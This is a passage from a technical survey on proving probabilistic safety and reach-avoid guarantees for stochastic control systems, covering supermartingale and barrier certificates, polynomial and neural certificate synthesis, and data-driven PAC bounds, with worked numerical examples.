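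We can show that a RASM proves success with probability at least p by freezing the process when it reaches the target or when V reaches 1/(1 − p), whichever comes first. By Ville's inequality, V reaches that level in at most a fraction 1 − p of runs. As with a ranking supermartingale, the average fall of ε per step limits the average number of steps before the process freezes, here to at most 1/ε, so the probability that it never freezes is 0. The remaining runs, a fraction of at least p, therefore reach the target without V ever reaching the level required in the unsafe set. Žikelić and colleagues use a general convergence theorem for supermartingales to show that the process freezes with probability 1. They also train neural networks to meet the four conditions.

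The linear example has a simple RASM, V(x) = x². Suppose the system starts anywhere with |x| ≤ 1 and the target is |x| ≤ 0.5. On the unsafe set V is at least 4, so p = 0.75. Outside the target the expected change in V is 0.01 − 0.19x², which is at most −0.0375. This proves that the state reaches the target before failing with probability at least 0.75, and that it takes at most 27 steps on average to either reach the target or fail. Without noise, reaching the target would take seven steps, and the true probability of success is nearly 1, so the bound is loose again. But it holds over an infinite horizon with Gaussian noise, where a bound on ever failing was impossible.

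An alternative is to use two functions, a barrier certificate for safety and a ranking supermartingale for progress to the target. Cao and colleagues compare reach-avoid conditions and show that this approach fails in cases like the example. The barrier certificate has to bound the probability of staying safe forever, which is 0 in these cases, even though the system may be very likely to reach the target before it becomes unsafe.

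They also object that the original RASM definition defines V only on a bounded region that the system can never leave, since many systems have no such region. If the next state can fall outside the region, V has no value there, so its expected value is undefined and the theorem no longer applies. Defining V outside the region too, and requiring it to be at least 1/(1 − p) there, fixes this. The function x² already meets this requirement.

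### Whether a good enough certificate exists

When a search finds no certificate, the system may be less safe than required, or the conditions for a certificate may be so strict that no function meets them. A completeness theorem rules out the second explanation because it establishes that a certificate exists whenever the guarantee holds.

*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Xue, 2024) gives such a theorem for safety over an infinite horizon. For a given starting state, there is a function that meets the barrier conditions and proves a safety probability of p if and only if the true probability is at least p. The exact failure probability is again the certificate that always works.

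Reach-avoid guarantees are harder because of the runs that wander for ever. A function that counts them as successes satisfies the same recursion as one that counts them as failures. Xue's way round this is a discount. The certificate h is now a lower estimate of the probability of success, at most 1 on the target and at most 0 outside the safe set, and elsewhere it must satisfy

h(x) ≤ γ · E[h(next)]

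for some γ slightly below 1. A success after n steps then counts only as γⁿ, and endless wandering counts as 0. This undercounts success, so the theorem promises a certificate only if the true probability is strictly greater than the required one. The undercount shrinks as γ approaches 1.

That result covered a single starting state. In December 2025, Cao and colleagues still listed extending it to a set of starting states as an open question. Xue and Luke Ong settled it in 2026, but with functions that may have jumps, which are hard to handle with optimization programs and neural networks. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) then proved that a continuous certificate also exists, and even a polynomial one.

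The stronger theorem has stronger assumptions. All states that the system can reach in one step from the safe set must lie in a bounded region, which excludes Gaussian noise. The noise must also spread the next state out in every direction, so that a very small region of the state space always has a very small probability. The pendulum from the beginning does not meet this second assumption. Its disturbance acts only on the angular velocity, and the new angle follows from the new velocity, so the possible next states form a line, which has zero area but probability 1. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) makes a similar assumption for stochastic differential equations. Disturbances to mechanical systems are mostly forces, which change positions only through velocities, so the assumption will often fail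 for robots. A robot may still have a continuous certificate in that case, but these theorems do not guarantee one.

### Requirements beyond reaching and avoiding

Some requirements describe longer patterns over time. A patrol drone may have to return to its charger repeatedly, or stay below a certain height until it has clearance. Linear temporal logic expresses such requirements formally, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Abate and colleagues extended supermartingale certificates to all requirements in this logic, and to a somewhat larger class called ω-regular.

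The method translates the requirement into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks which parts of the pattern have occurred. The automaton's state becomes part of the system's state. The certificate has two parts. A barrier function bounds the probability of leaving some region I, and further functions, which resemble ranking supermartingales, prove that a run that stays in I meets the requirement with probability 1. If the barrier function is at most 0.1 at the start, the requirement holds with probability at least 0.9.

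Abate and colleagues illustrate the method with a gambler who wins each round with probability 0.51, starts with 10 units and plays until ruined. The exact probability of ruin is 67.03 percent. If I contains the fortunes below 50, the certificate proves that this probability is at least 62 percent. The bound rises to 66 percent with fortunes below 100 and to 67.02 percent with fortunes below 200. In general, I can be chosen to bring the bound within any error greater than zero of the exact probability, and for a system with finitely many states the error can be zero.

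This theorem covers the choice of region, but the functions for the second part may not exist. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a casino that lends without limit and tosses a fair coin for gamblers with money and a slightly unfavourable one for gamblers in debt. With probability 1, every gambler ends up in debt for good. Yet the average time before a gambler with money first falls into debt is infinite. No nonnegative function can fall by a fixed ε per step until then, because such a function would make that average finite.

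Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues avoid this problem by breaking the requirement into separate proofs that the system ends up in certain absorbing regions, and they prove each one with existing termination rules that are known to be complete. This gives the first complete set of certificates for ω-regular requirements that hold with probability 1. For other probabilities, the certificates are complete up to an arbitrarily small error. These results apply to systems with countably many states, such as programs with integer variables. The decomposition also works for continuous states, such as those of a robot, but similarly complete rules for the termination proofs are missing there.

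### Finding the certificate

A theorem that a polynomial certificate exists does not limit the certificate's degree. Xue tested the discrete-time theorem on a two-variable system whose worst success rate in simulation was 84.45 percent. With polynomials of degree 8, the search could not prove even a 70 percent success rate. Degree 10 was enough for 80 percent, and 83 percent took degree 16. The discount factor γ mattered just as much. With γ = 0.9, no polynomial of degree up to 20 proved any of the tested success rates. This is not surprising, since a run that needs 50 steps then counts as only half a percent of a success.

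A polynomial of degree 16 has 153 coefficients in two variables and 5.3 million in ten. So even where the theory guarantees success at a high enough degree, the computation may be infeasible for a system of moderate size.

*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example of how bad the mismatch can be. The system is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.05w(t), where w(t) is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. It starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe set is 1.6 to 1.9. Polynomials of degree 3 prove a safety probability of 0.6 percent, those of degree 6 prove 10.8 percent, and those of degree 10 prove 38.9 percent.

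The system is almost perfectly safe. From 2.3 the next state is about 1.15, well past the unsafe strip, and landing in the strip would take a disturbance of nine standard deviations. The exact failure probability is 1 inside the strip and practically 0 just beside it. A low-degree polynomial cannot match such an abrupt change. Oumer and colleagues get tighter bounds by using several simple functions in turn instead of one complicated function. This brings the certificate closer to the recursion, where every step has its own function.

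A neural network search can fail where polynomial optimization succeeds, even though networks can represent more complicated shapes than low-degree polynomials. Cao and colleagues tried networks on two systems for which polynomial optimization had found certificates, and the network search found none. They used small networks and allowed only ten rounds of training and checking, so larger networks or more rounds might have changed the result.

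Failing to find a certificate is therefore weak evidence that a controller is unsafe. A second certificate that bounds the same probability from the other side gives better evidence. Abate and colleagues obtain one by applying their method to the opposite requirement. For the gambler with favourable odds, now starting with 50 units, they bound the probability that the fortune reaches 100 before it drops below 10. The bounds are 61 and 100 percent with polynomials of degree 2, and 80.7 and 88.0 percent with polynomials of degree 5. If a safety case required a probability of at least 90 percent, no better certificate could help, and the system would have to change. If it required 82 percent, it would be worth searching further, since the exact value is 82.8 percent.

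## Training a neural certificate and proving it everywhere

Finding a certificate requires a family of functions to search and a way to prove inequalities at infinitely many states. Sum-of-squares programming, the older method, searches over polynomials and proves the inequalities by algebra. Neural networks can represent far more functions, but this algebra does not work for them, and the proof becomes the step that takes the most computation.

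### Polynomial certificates

The linear system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t) from the previous section, with failure at |x| ≥ 2, shows how the algebra works. For the certificate B(x) = x²/4 with c = 0.0025, the expected-decrease condition requires that

x²/4 + 0.0025 − (0.81x² + 0.01)/4

is never negative. The expression simplifies to 0.0475x², which is a square, so the condition holds at every state. The condition B ≥ 1 applies only on the unsafe set, where x² − 4 ≥ 0. It follows from the identity

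x²/4 − 1 = ¼ · (x² − 4),

because the right-hand side is nonnegative wherever x² − 4 is. The factor ¼ is an example of a multiplier. In larger problems the multipliers are themselves sums of squares, and the computer has to find them along with the certificate.

*StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full program for a horizon of T steps. The solver chooses the coefficients of B and of the multipliers, the allowed rise c, and an upper limit η on B over the initial set. It minimises the bound η + cT while requiring that B and one expression for each of the remaining conditions are sums of squares. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, so the solver can find the best certificate that the chosen polynomial degrees allow.

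The method works only if the expected next value of B is also a polynomial in x. This holds when the dynamics are polynomial and the noise has known moments, as Gaussian noise does. A neural controller generally makes the dynamics non-polynomial, as does the pendulum's sin θ. Lifting can address this by adding variables until the dynamics become polynomial. In continuous time, for example, sin θ changes at the rate v · cos θ and cos θ at the rate −v · sin θ, so replacing θ with separate variables for its sine and cosine makes these terms polynomial but gives the system three variables instead of two. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) tested lifting on two robot models. Seven barriers for one model and six for the other covered more than 99 percent of the test states, while the search with a piecewise model needed 26 and 15 barriers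 and covered less.

Another approach cuts the safe set into boxes and bounds the dynamics in each box between two affine functions (linear functions plus a constant). The StochasticBarrier.jl toolbox accepts such bounds. For a unicycle model with four state variables, its sum-of-squares search gave only a vacuous bound, while a cruder certificate with one constant value per box gave a useful one.

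Even for polynomial systems, the search takes a lot of computation because the number of coefficients grows steeply. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization*, state that the worst-case computation grows with the cube of this number. At degree 8, going from two variables to eight could therefore multiply the computation by 23 million.

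### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues used a neural network as the certificate instead of a polynomial, and replaced the algebra with a loop between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a policy π and a candidate certificate V. The verifier either proves that V meets the RASM conditions or returns states where the proof fails.

Training both networks from random weights tends to be unstable. The learner therefore first trains the policy alone with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

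It then turns each condition into a loss, a number that is zero when the condition holds at all the training states and grows with the size of the violation. V has to be at most 1 on the initial set, so if its highest value at any initial training state is 1.3, the loss is 0.3. On the unsafe set, V has to be at least 1/(1 − p), where p is the required probability of success, and the loss is the largest shortfall. For the expected-decrease condition, the learner samples several disturbances at each training state, averages V over the resulting next states and compares the average with V at the current state. The average is only an estimate, but the proof does not use it. Nonnegativity needs no loss because the network's last layer outputs only positive numbers.

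Gradient descent then adjusts both networks to reduce the sum of the losses. Where V does not decrease, training can reshape V or change the policy so that it steers towards states where V is lower. Another loss penalizes steepness in both networks, because steep networks are harder to verify.

When the verifier finds states that violate a condition, the learner adds them to its training states and trains again. The verifier uses a finer grid in the next round. The loop ends with a proof, or with "unknown" if time runs out.

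### How a finite grid covers every state

The verifier cannot evaluate the expected change at every state, so it does this at the points of a grid and demands more than the theorem requires. At each grid point x̃ outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − p), it checks that

E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), w))] < V(x̃) − τK.

Here τ is the mesh size. Every state lies within L1 distance τ (the sum of the absolute differences in the coordinates) of some grid point. The constant K is L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1), where L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy.

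This margin is enough to cover any state x within τ of the grid point x̃. The policy's actions at the two states differ by at most L_π · τ, so state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1) · τ. Under the same disturbance, the next states then differ by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ, and V at those next states differs by at most L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ. V at x and x̃ differs by at most L_V · τ. These two differences add up to at most τK, so if the expected value of V falls by more than τK at x̃, it also falls at x.

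The expectation has no simple formula when V is a neural network, so the verifier computes an upper bound. It divides the range of the disturbance into cells, bounds V from above over the next states each cell can produce, and sums these bounds weighted by the cells' probabilities. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The sum is never below the true expectation, but it can be far above it because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0. The verifier also uses interval arithmetic to check the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets, a whole cell of states at a time.

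In the linear system, the margin determines how fine the grid must be. The RASM was V(x) = x² and the target was |x| ≤ 0.5. If V levels off just above 4, its slope is at most about 4, and because the example has no separate controller, K is 4 · (0.9 + 1) = 7.6. At the edge of the target, V falls by only 0.0375 per step on average, so τ has to be below 0.005 and the grid needs about 300 points. At |x| = 2 the average fall is 0.75, so a mesh twenty times coarser would be enough there.

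A computer checks 300 points instantly, but the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. With cells of side 0.001, a unit square has 10⁶ cells and a six-dimensional unit cube has 10¹⁸, which would take 32 years to check at a billion cells per second. The cells also have to be smaller in higher dimensions. Because distance is a sum over coordinates, keeping the same τ in six dimensions requires cells with a third of the side length used in two, which raises their number to 7 × 10²⁰. A disturbance with several components adds more checks, because the verifier also has to divide the disturbance's range into cells at every grid point.

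### The first proofs and repairs

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with two state variables each. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and each run had a limit of three hours. The highest success probabilities the method proved were 93.3 percent for a linear system with limited control, 92.1 percent for an inverted pendulum and 90.4 percent for steering around two obstacles. For comparison, they trained certificates only for reaching the target and derived a safety bound from them afterwards. This gave 83.4 percent for the linear system, 47.9 percent for the pendulum and no result for the obstacle task.

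Another experiment used weaker policies, pretrained for 20 rounds instead of 100. With these policies held fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the learner could also change the policy, the method proved probabilities of 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for the obstacle task, but it still failed on the pendulum. The figure for the linear system was higher than after the longer pretraining, so the proved probabilities evidently depend on how the search happens to go as well as on how safe the policy is.

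A repaired policy is a different controller, and the certificate applies only to its new weights. If a safety case also relies on tests of the old policy, those tests would need to be rerun on the repaired one. An assessor who must judge a finished controller cannot repair it, and can use only the version of the method without repair, which failed on all three tasks.

### Probabilities close to 1

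A 90 percent guarantee allows one run in ten to fail, which is far too many for most safety cases. Proving a higher probability with the grid check takes far more computation because the grid must be much finer. If the initial and unsafe sets are a distance of 1 apart, V has to rise by at least 1/(1 − p) − 1 over that distance to prove a probability p. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 9 for 90 percent and 999,999 for 99.9999 percent, and K is at least as large as this constant. At an initial state V is at most 1, so it cannot fall by more than 1 in a step, and the margin τK cannot exceed 1 there. For 99.9999 percent, τ must therefore be below about one millionth around the initial set.

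Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, avoid this by training the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The logarithm has to be at most 0 on the initial set and at least log(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe set. At a distance of 1, a probability of 99.9999 percent then requires a Lipschitz constant of only about 14. The expected-decrease condition becomes

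log E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), w)))] ≤ V(x) − ε,

and if V satisfies all the new conditions, exp(V) is a RASM. Badings and colleagues call V a logarithmic RASM, or logRASM.

The c-martingale examples show why this shape is a good choice. For the linear system, exp(5x² − 20) gave a far better bound than x²/4, and its logarithm is the quadratic 5x² − 20. With this shape, a network with moderate slopes can represent an extremely steep certificate.

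Taking the logarithm also allows a coarser grid. An error of τK in the logarithm multiplies the certificate by at most e^(τK), so the error is small wherever the certificate is small. Badings and colleagues give an example with p = 99.99 percent in which the logarithmic check allows a mesh of 0.001, while a direct check of exp(V) with the same margin would need a mesh more than 60 times finer. Because this applies in each dimension, the direct check would need at least 3,600 times as many grid points in two dimensions and about 13 million times as many in four. A disadvantage of the logarithm is that the left-hand side of the new condition is never smaller than the expected value of V. In the experiments, the gain from the smaller range outweighed this disadvantage.

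Badings and colleagues also tightened the Lipschitz constants. Computing the smallest valid constant of a network exactly is intractable, so verifiers usually multiply together a limit for each layer. For the small network

max(0, 4x − y) + 2 · max(0, y − x),

this product is 10. But the first neuron affects the output only half as much as the second, and taking this into account lowers the figure to 6. The activation function max(0, z) is also the average of z and |z|, and using this fact as well gives 4, which is the exact value for this network. K contains the constants of policy and certificate multiplied together, so savings on the two networks multiply as well. For the networks in the experiments, the calculation took 0.2 seconds, while a specialized solver usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better constant. Speed matters here because the networks change in every round.

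Their verifier also refines the grid only where this can help. If V violates a condition at a grid point, a finer mesh cannot remove the violation, so the verifier returns that state to the learner. If V satisfies the condition there but not by the required margin, the verifier splits the cell. In the linear example, a mesh fitted to the average fall at each state would need about 70 points instead of 300.

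The table covers four tasks with two state variables, three of them from Žikelić and colleagues. Badings and colleagues ran each task with ten random seeds and counted a probability as proved if at least eight runs finished within 30 minutes. Compared with the first experiments, the results with the original conditions are better on the linear system but worse on the pendulum and the obstacles, perhaps partly because of the shorter time limit.

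| Task | Highest probability with the original conditions | Highest probability with logarithms and tighter constants |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% in 699 s | 99.9999% in 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | 99.9999% in 175 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 80% in 721 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 80% in 252 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |

With the new method, proving a higher probability takes little extra time. The proof for the pendulum took 77 seconds at 80 percent and 137 seconds at 99.9999 percent. The higher figure means a failure probability of at most one in a million, which is in the range that safety cases use, such as the 10⁻⁴ per demand mentioned earlier.

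The proof becomes harder with more state variables. Of two tasks with three state variables, one reached 99.9999 percent in about eight minutes, while the other reached 99.99 percent but failed at the highest level. On a task with four, Badings and colleagues proved 99.99 percent within 90 minutes for only five of the ten seeds.

The results also depend on how the policy was trained. Badings and colleagues started from policies trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms, without any penalty for steepness. Most could still be brought to 99.9999 percent, but no single choice of settings worked on every task, and longer pretraining for reward tended to make verification slower. Under one setting, verification of the obstacle-avoidance policies from two of the algorithms succeeded after 100,000 training steps but failed after a million.

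### Other ways to check a network

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) needs neither a grid nor Lipschitz constants. It searches for a state that violates a condition and, if there is none, proves that none exists. Badings and colleagues note that such solvers do not scale to large networks. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) adds that some solvers work only to a numerical tolerance and can report false counterexamples, which lead to extra rounds of training.

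Linear bound propagation is closer to interval arithmetic, but it encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. This preserves some of the dependence between neurons, so x − x comes out as 0. If the bounds over a region are still too loose, the verifier splits the region and bounds each part separately, a procedure called branch and bound. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that the number of splits can be exponential in the worst case. To check the expected-decrease condition this way, the verifier also needs piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics.

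A newer approach puts the bounds into the loss. Training then reduces a bound on the worst violation anywhere in a region, instead of the violations at sample states. When the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere, so no separate verification step is needed. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) does this with zonotopes, which are polytopes that a computer can push through a network by matrix multiplication. Each training step takes polynomial time, and the method outperformed earlier ones on most benchmarks. But verifying a network exactly is still hard, so a bound that is quick to compute has to be loose in some cases, and the loss may stay above zero even for a valid certificate.

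Kong and colleagues apply the same principle to stochastic differential equations. In continuous time, the expected-decrease condition contains second derivatives of the certificate. This rules out the common activation max(0, z), which has a kink, so they use smooth activations. They divide the state space into cells and bound each condition over every cell. During training, the program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

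They compared this method with the continuous-time method of Neustroev and colleagues, which trains on samples and verifies afterwards. The benchmark was geometric Brownian motion, a process whose noise grows with the state, and the required probability was 95 percent. With three state variables, the older method ran out of memory at 434,186 cells, while the new one finished in 11 minutes with 7,319 cells. The new method took 71 minutes with four variables, and nearly 32 hours and 342,208 cells with five. If the time grew 27-fold again, as it did from four variables to five, a six-variable proof would take more than a month.

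Training the controller together with the certificate takes more computation. The largest systems proved this way had three variables. One was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which has to change from near-hover to forward flight. Proving a 95 percent probability of success took 23 hours. All the simulated runs succeeded, so the true probability is probably well above that. Kong and colleagues also report a ten-variable result, but it relies on random samples of the state space and leaves a small part of it unchecked.

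### Longer tasks and larger systems

Some long tasks can be split into stages. A drone that has to take off, cross a building site and land can have a separate policy and RASM for each stage, as long as every state in one stage's target is a permitted starting state for the next. The guaranteed probability for the whole task is then the product of the probabilities for each stage. Ten stages at 99 percent each give 90.4 percent overall, and ten at 99.9999 percent give 99.999 percent, so composition became much more useful once very high probabilities could be proved. Each proof can cover a smaller region and a simpler policy, but it still has to cover all the state variables, so the computation needed still grows exponentially with their number.

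Reusing the value function that many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate would also reduce the work of training a certificate. This function gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with suitable rewards the value function yields a certificate. Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 for each step in a target set that it should visit again and again. Until the next visit, each step brings the reward closer and removes one factor of γ, so the value rises on average. Subtracting the value from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a nonnegative function that falls on average, as a ranking supermartingale does. The proof covers every requirement in linear temporal logic, provided that the policy meets the requirement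 with probability 1 and that the expected waiting times have a common upper limit.

Abate and colleagues tested this on a slippery maze of 20 by 20 cells, where they could calculate the value functions exactly. For each of eight requirements, the certificate was valid for a policy that met the requirement and invalid for one that did not. They left continuous systems with neural value functions for future work, and the margins could be a problem there. If γ is 0.99 and the expected wait is at most 100 steps, the theorem guarantees an average fall of only 0.0037 per step, for a function that ranges from 0 to 100. To be sure of preserving that fall, a network would have to approximate the value function to within about 0.0018 everywhere, and a verifier would still have to check the result.

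The largest recent proof of this kind uses polynomials again. Mazouz and colleagues give each time step its own polynomial, as in the dynamic programming recursion, because a single function for all steps makes the bound loose. Earlier work solved for all these polynomials at once, which required computation that grew, in the worst case, with the cube of the number of steps. Because the condition for each polynomial involves only the one before it, Mazouz and colleagues solve for them one at a time. The computation then grows linearly with the number of steps, and the memory required stays constant.

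The drawback is that the program has to fix the early polynomials before it can compute which choice will give the best final bound. Instead, it makes each polynomial as large as possible at sample points, since these certificates are lower estimates of the probability of success. The samples affect only how good the bound is, because every polynomial still has to satisfy the exact conditions. Solving one step at a time also allows higher degrees. For an aircraft model with three variables and a horizon of 20 steps, a single polynomial of degree 12 proved a success probability of at least 8.6 percent. Solving for all steps at once proved 88.6 percent with degree 8 and ran out of memory at degree 10. The new method proved 95.6 percent with degree 20, in slightly less time.

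With this method, Mazouz and colleagues proved a success probability of 95.2 percent for a quadrotor model with eight state variables, and 97.8 percent when the program also designed the controller. This is probably among the largest systems with a complete probabilistic certificate. However, the model is linear, and the designed controllers are polynomials of degree 2, not neural networks. The proof covers 20 steps of 0.01 seconds each, or 0.2 seconds of flight. A minute of flight would take 300 times as many steps and, by their estimate, about 300 times as much computation. The proof also subtracts any slack in a step's condition from the final probability, and over 6,000 steps even an average slack of 0.0002 would make the bound vacuous.

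## Certificates when the dynamics are known only from data

To check the expected-decrease condition, a verifier averages the certificate over the possible next states, which requires both the dynamics f and the disturbance distribution d. Often an engineer has neither, and may have only recordings of the machine or a simulator too complicated to write out as equations. The engineer can then fit a model to the data and certify the model. A second option is to impose the certificate's conditions on the sampled data and bound the chance that they fail elsewhere. A third is to test a finished controller and certificate on fresh runs.

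### Certifying a learned model

Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) give an early example of certifying a fitted model in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*. Their model is x(t+1) = F(x(t)) + v(t), where F is a neural network that represents the machine and controller together and v is Gaussian noise with a known covariance. They use linear bounds on F in each region of the safe set and search for a degree-4 barrier certificate by sum-of-squares programming, as in the previous section.

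The training data came from simulators. All the pendulum networks modelled the same pendulum under the same kind of controller, but the proved probability of safety fell with depth. With 480 regions, it was 99.5 percent for a network with one hidden layer, 78.8 percent with three and 12.4 percent with five. Most of this drop probably comes from looser bounds on the deeper networks. For a six-variable model of a two-link pendulum, the proved probability was 8.8 percent. Adding a controller that intervenes where the certificate rises too much brought most of the models to at least 95 percent. The figures seem to cover only a single step. For the five-layer network, the allowed rise c is 0.827 per step, so the bound would be vacuous after two steps.

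The theorem is about F and v, and it does not bound the difference between F and the machine. A low validation error does not provide that bound, because it is an average over test points and the proof needs a bound at every state. With a proved bound e on the error, one could require the expected-decrease condition for every next state within e of the prediction. The certificate would then cover the machine too, but e would itself have to come from data.

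*Neural Barriers* (2026) estimates such an error range while the controller runs. A network predicts the part of the motion that the basic model leaves out, and the method places an interval around that prediction. In the experiments, the interval was designed to contain the true value 60 percent of the time, and the measured rate was near or above that. Such an interval is useful to a controller that has to adapt, but it is much weaker than a limit that holds at every state.

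### A theorem for unknown disturbances

The problem is easier if the engineer knows f and lacks only the distribution of the disturbances. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, treat this case with the scenario approach, which replaces a condition on all possible disturbances with the same condition on N recorded ones, w₁ to w_N. They search for a function h such that

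1. h(x) ≤ 0 at every unsafe state that the system can reach in one step from the safe set,
2. h(f(x, wᵢ)) ≥ γ · h(x) for every safe state x and every recorded disturbance wᵢ,

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Let S be the set of safe states where h is positive. If the system is in S and one of the recorded disturbances occurs, h stays positive, so the next state is also in S.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that the disturbances are bounded, and that h is a weighted sum of m fixed terms, such as the monomials of a polynomial. The recorded disturbances must be independent draws from the distribution that will also govern later operation. If

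N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + m),

then with confidence at least 1 − β, either S is empty or the system stays in S for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, from every starting state in S. Guarantees of this form are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct".

A degree-4 polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the formula gives 200 · (6.9 + 15), or 4,382 samples. The system then stays in S for five steps with probability at least 95.1 percent.

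So few samples are enough because h depends on only a few of them. The search for h is a convex problem with m unknowns, so if one more disturbance were drawn, the solution would depend on at most m of the N + 1, and deleting any other would leave h unchanged. If the new disturbance violates condition 2 for the h found from the first N, including it changes h, so it must be one of those m. The draws are independent and identically distributed, so each disturbance is equally likely to be the newest, and the probability of a violation is at most m/(N + 1) on average, here 0.34 percent. The theorem requires more samples than this average suggests because it also limits how often an unlucky recording gives an h whose violation probability exceeds ε. Condition 2 covers all safe states at once, so a disturbance that satisfies it is harmless from any safe state, and the probability of T harmless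 disturbances in a row is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ.

Long horizons require many samples. Keeping the pendulum in S for an hour, or 72,000 steps, with probability 99 percent requires an ε of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Even with 15 coefficients, this takes 314 million samples, or six months of recording at 20 per second. The first calculation needs only 4,382 disturbances, which a drone could record in under four minutes, but they might all come from the same spell of wind, in which case they would not be independent and the theorem would not apply.

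Wu and colleagues tested the method on polynomial systems with up to six variables, always with 99.9 percent confidence. In one system, the disturbance can reach 0.6 but is usually below 0.1. A worst-case certificate of degree 8, which has to allow for the full range, covered 45 percent of the safe set. The sampled method covered 65 percent with degree 4 and ε = 0.01. For a predator-prey model, the worst-case method found no region, while the sampled method covered 73 percent of the safe set with ε = 0.1. The sampled method covered 97 percent of the safe set for the six-variable system, also with ε = 0.1, but with this ε the guarantee falls to 35 percent after ten steps.

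For a jet engine model with large disturbances, the sampled method failed even with ε = 0.99. Wu and colleagues' alternative for such cases replaces a barrier certificate's expected next value with the sample average plus a small margin. For the jet engine, the resulting bound on the probability of leaving the safe set in one step averaged 0.48 over the states. With the true distribution it averaged 0.47, so nearly all of the looseness comes from the certificate rather than from not knowing the distribution.

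This other method covers only one step because its guarantee holds separately at each state. For any given state, at least 99.9 percent of recordings give a correct bound there. Every recording might still give wrong bounds at some states, which can differ between recordings, and a trajectory could reach those states. The theorem above is stronger because at least 99.9 percent of recordings give a bound that is correct at all states of S simultaneously.

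### Confidence and failure probability

In the theorem, ε refers to the randomness of a future disturbance, and in similar theorems to that of a whole future run, while β refers to the randomness of the data used to construct the certificate. Once the data have been recorded, the true failure probability is a fixed number, and the stated bound is either right or wrong. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) explains confidence in the frequentist sense that if one repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, at most a fraction β of the repetitions would produce a wrong bound.

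Before anyone has collected the data, the chance that the procedure issues a certificate and a single later run then fails is at most ε + β. But this sum is misleading when many runs rely on the same certificate. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁴ per run, β is 10⁻³, and operators carry out 10,000 runs. If the sum, 0.11 percent, were each run's independent chance of failure, about 11 runs would fail. The theorem instead gives 99.9 percent confidence that the expected number of failures is at most one. In the remaining cases the theorem gives no limit, and all 10,000 runs could fail because they rely on the same misleading data. A safety case therefore has to state ε and β separately.

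Raising the confidence also takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the bound on failure probability. In the example with 4,382 samples, lowering β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ raises the requirement only to 7,145, whereas lowering ε by a factor of ten raises it tenfold. A bound that holds with 99.9999999 percent confidence can still allow one run in ten to fail.

### Unknown dynamics, sampled state by state

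Salamati and colleagues assume that f and the distribution of the disturbances are unknown. They draw random states, start the system several times from each, and record the next states. They then search by computer for a polynomial that satisfies the barrier conditions at the sampled states. In these conditions, the polynomial's average over the recorded next states, plus a margin δ, replaces its expectation.

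Chebyshev's inequality gives the number of repetitions needed at each state as M/(δ²β_s), where M is an upper limit on the variance of the certificate's next value and β_s is the allowed chance of error in this step. If M, δ and β_s are all 0.01, each state needs 10,000 repetitions. A Lipschitz constant then extends the conditions from the sampled states to their neighbours, as in the grid check of the previous section. If the margins are large enough, the barrier bound holds from every permitted starting state with confidence 1 − 3β − β_s.

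This guarantee is nearly as strong as a proof with a known model, but it requires bounds on the variance and the Lipschitz constant, which both depend on the unknown f. Salamati and colleagues suggest estimating the Lipschitz constant from data, but the estimate can be too low, and the stated confidence does not account for that. The method also requires an engineer to start the machine from any chosen state thousands of times, which is realistic mainly in a simulator.

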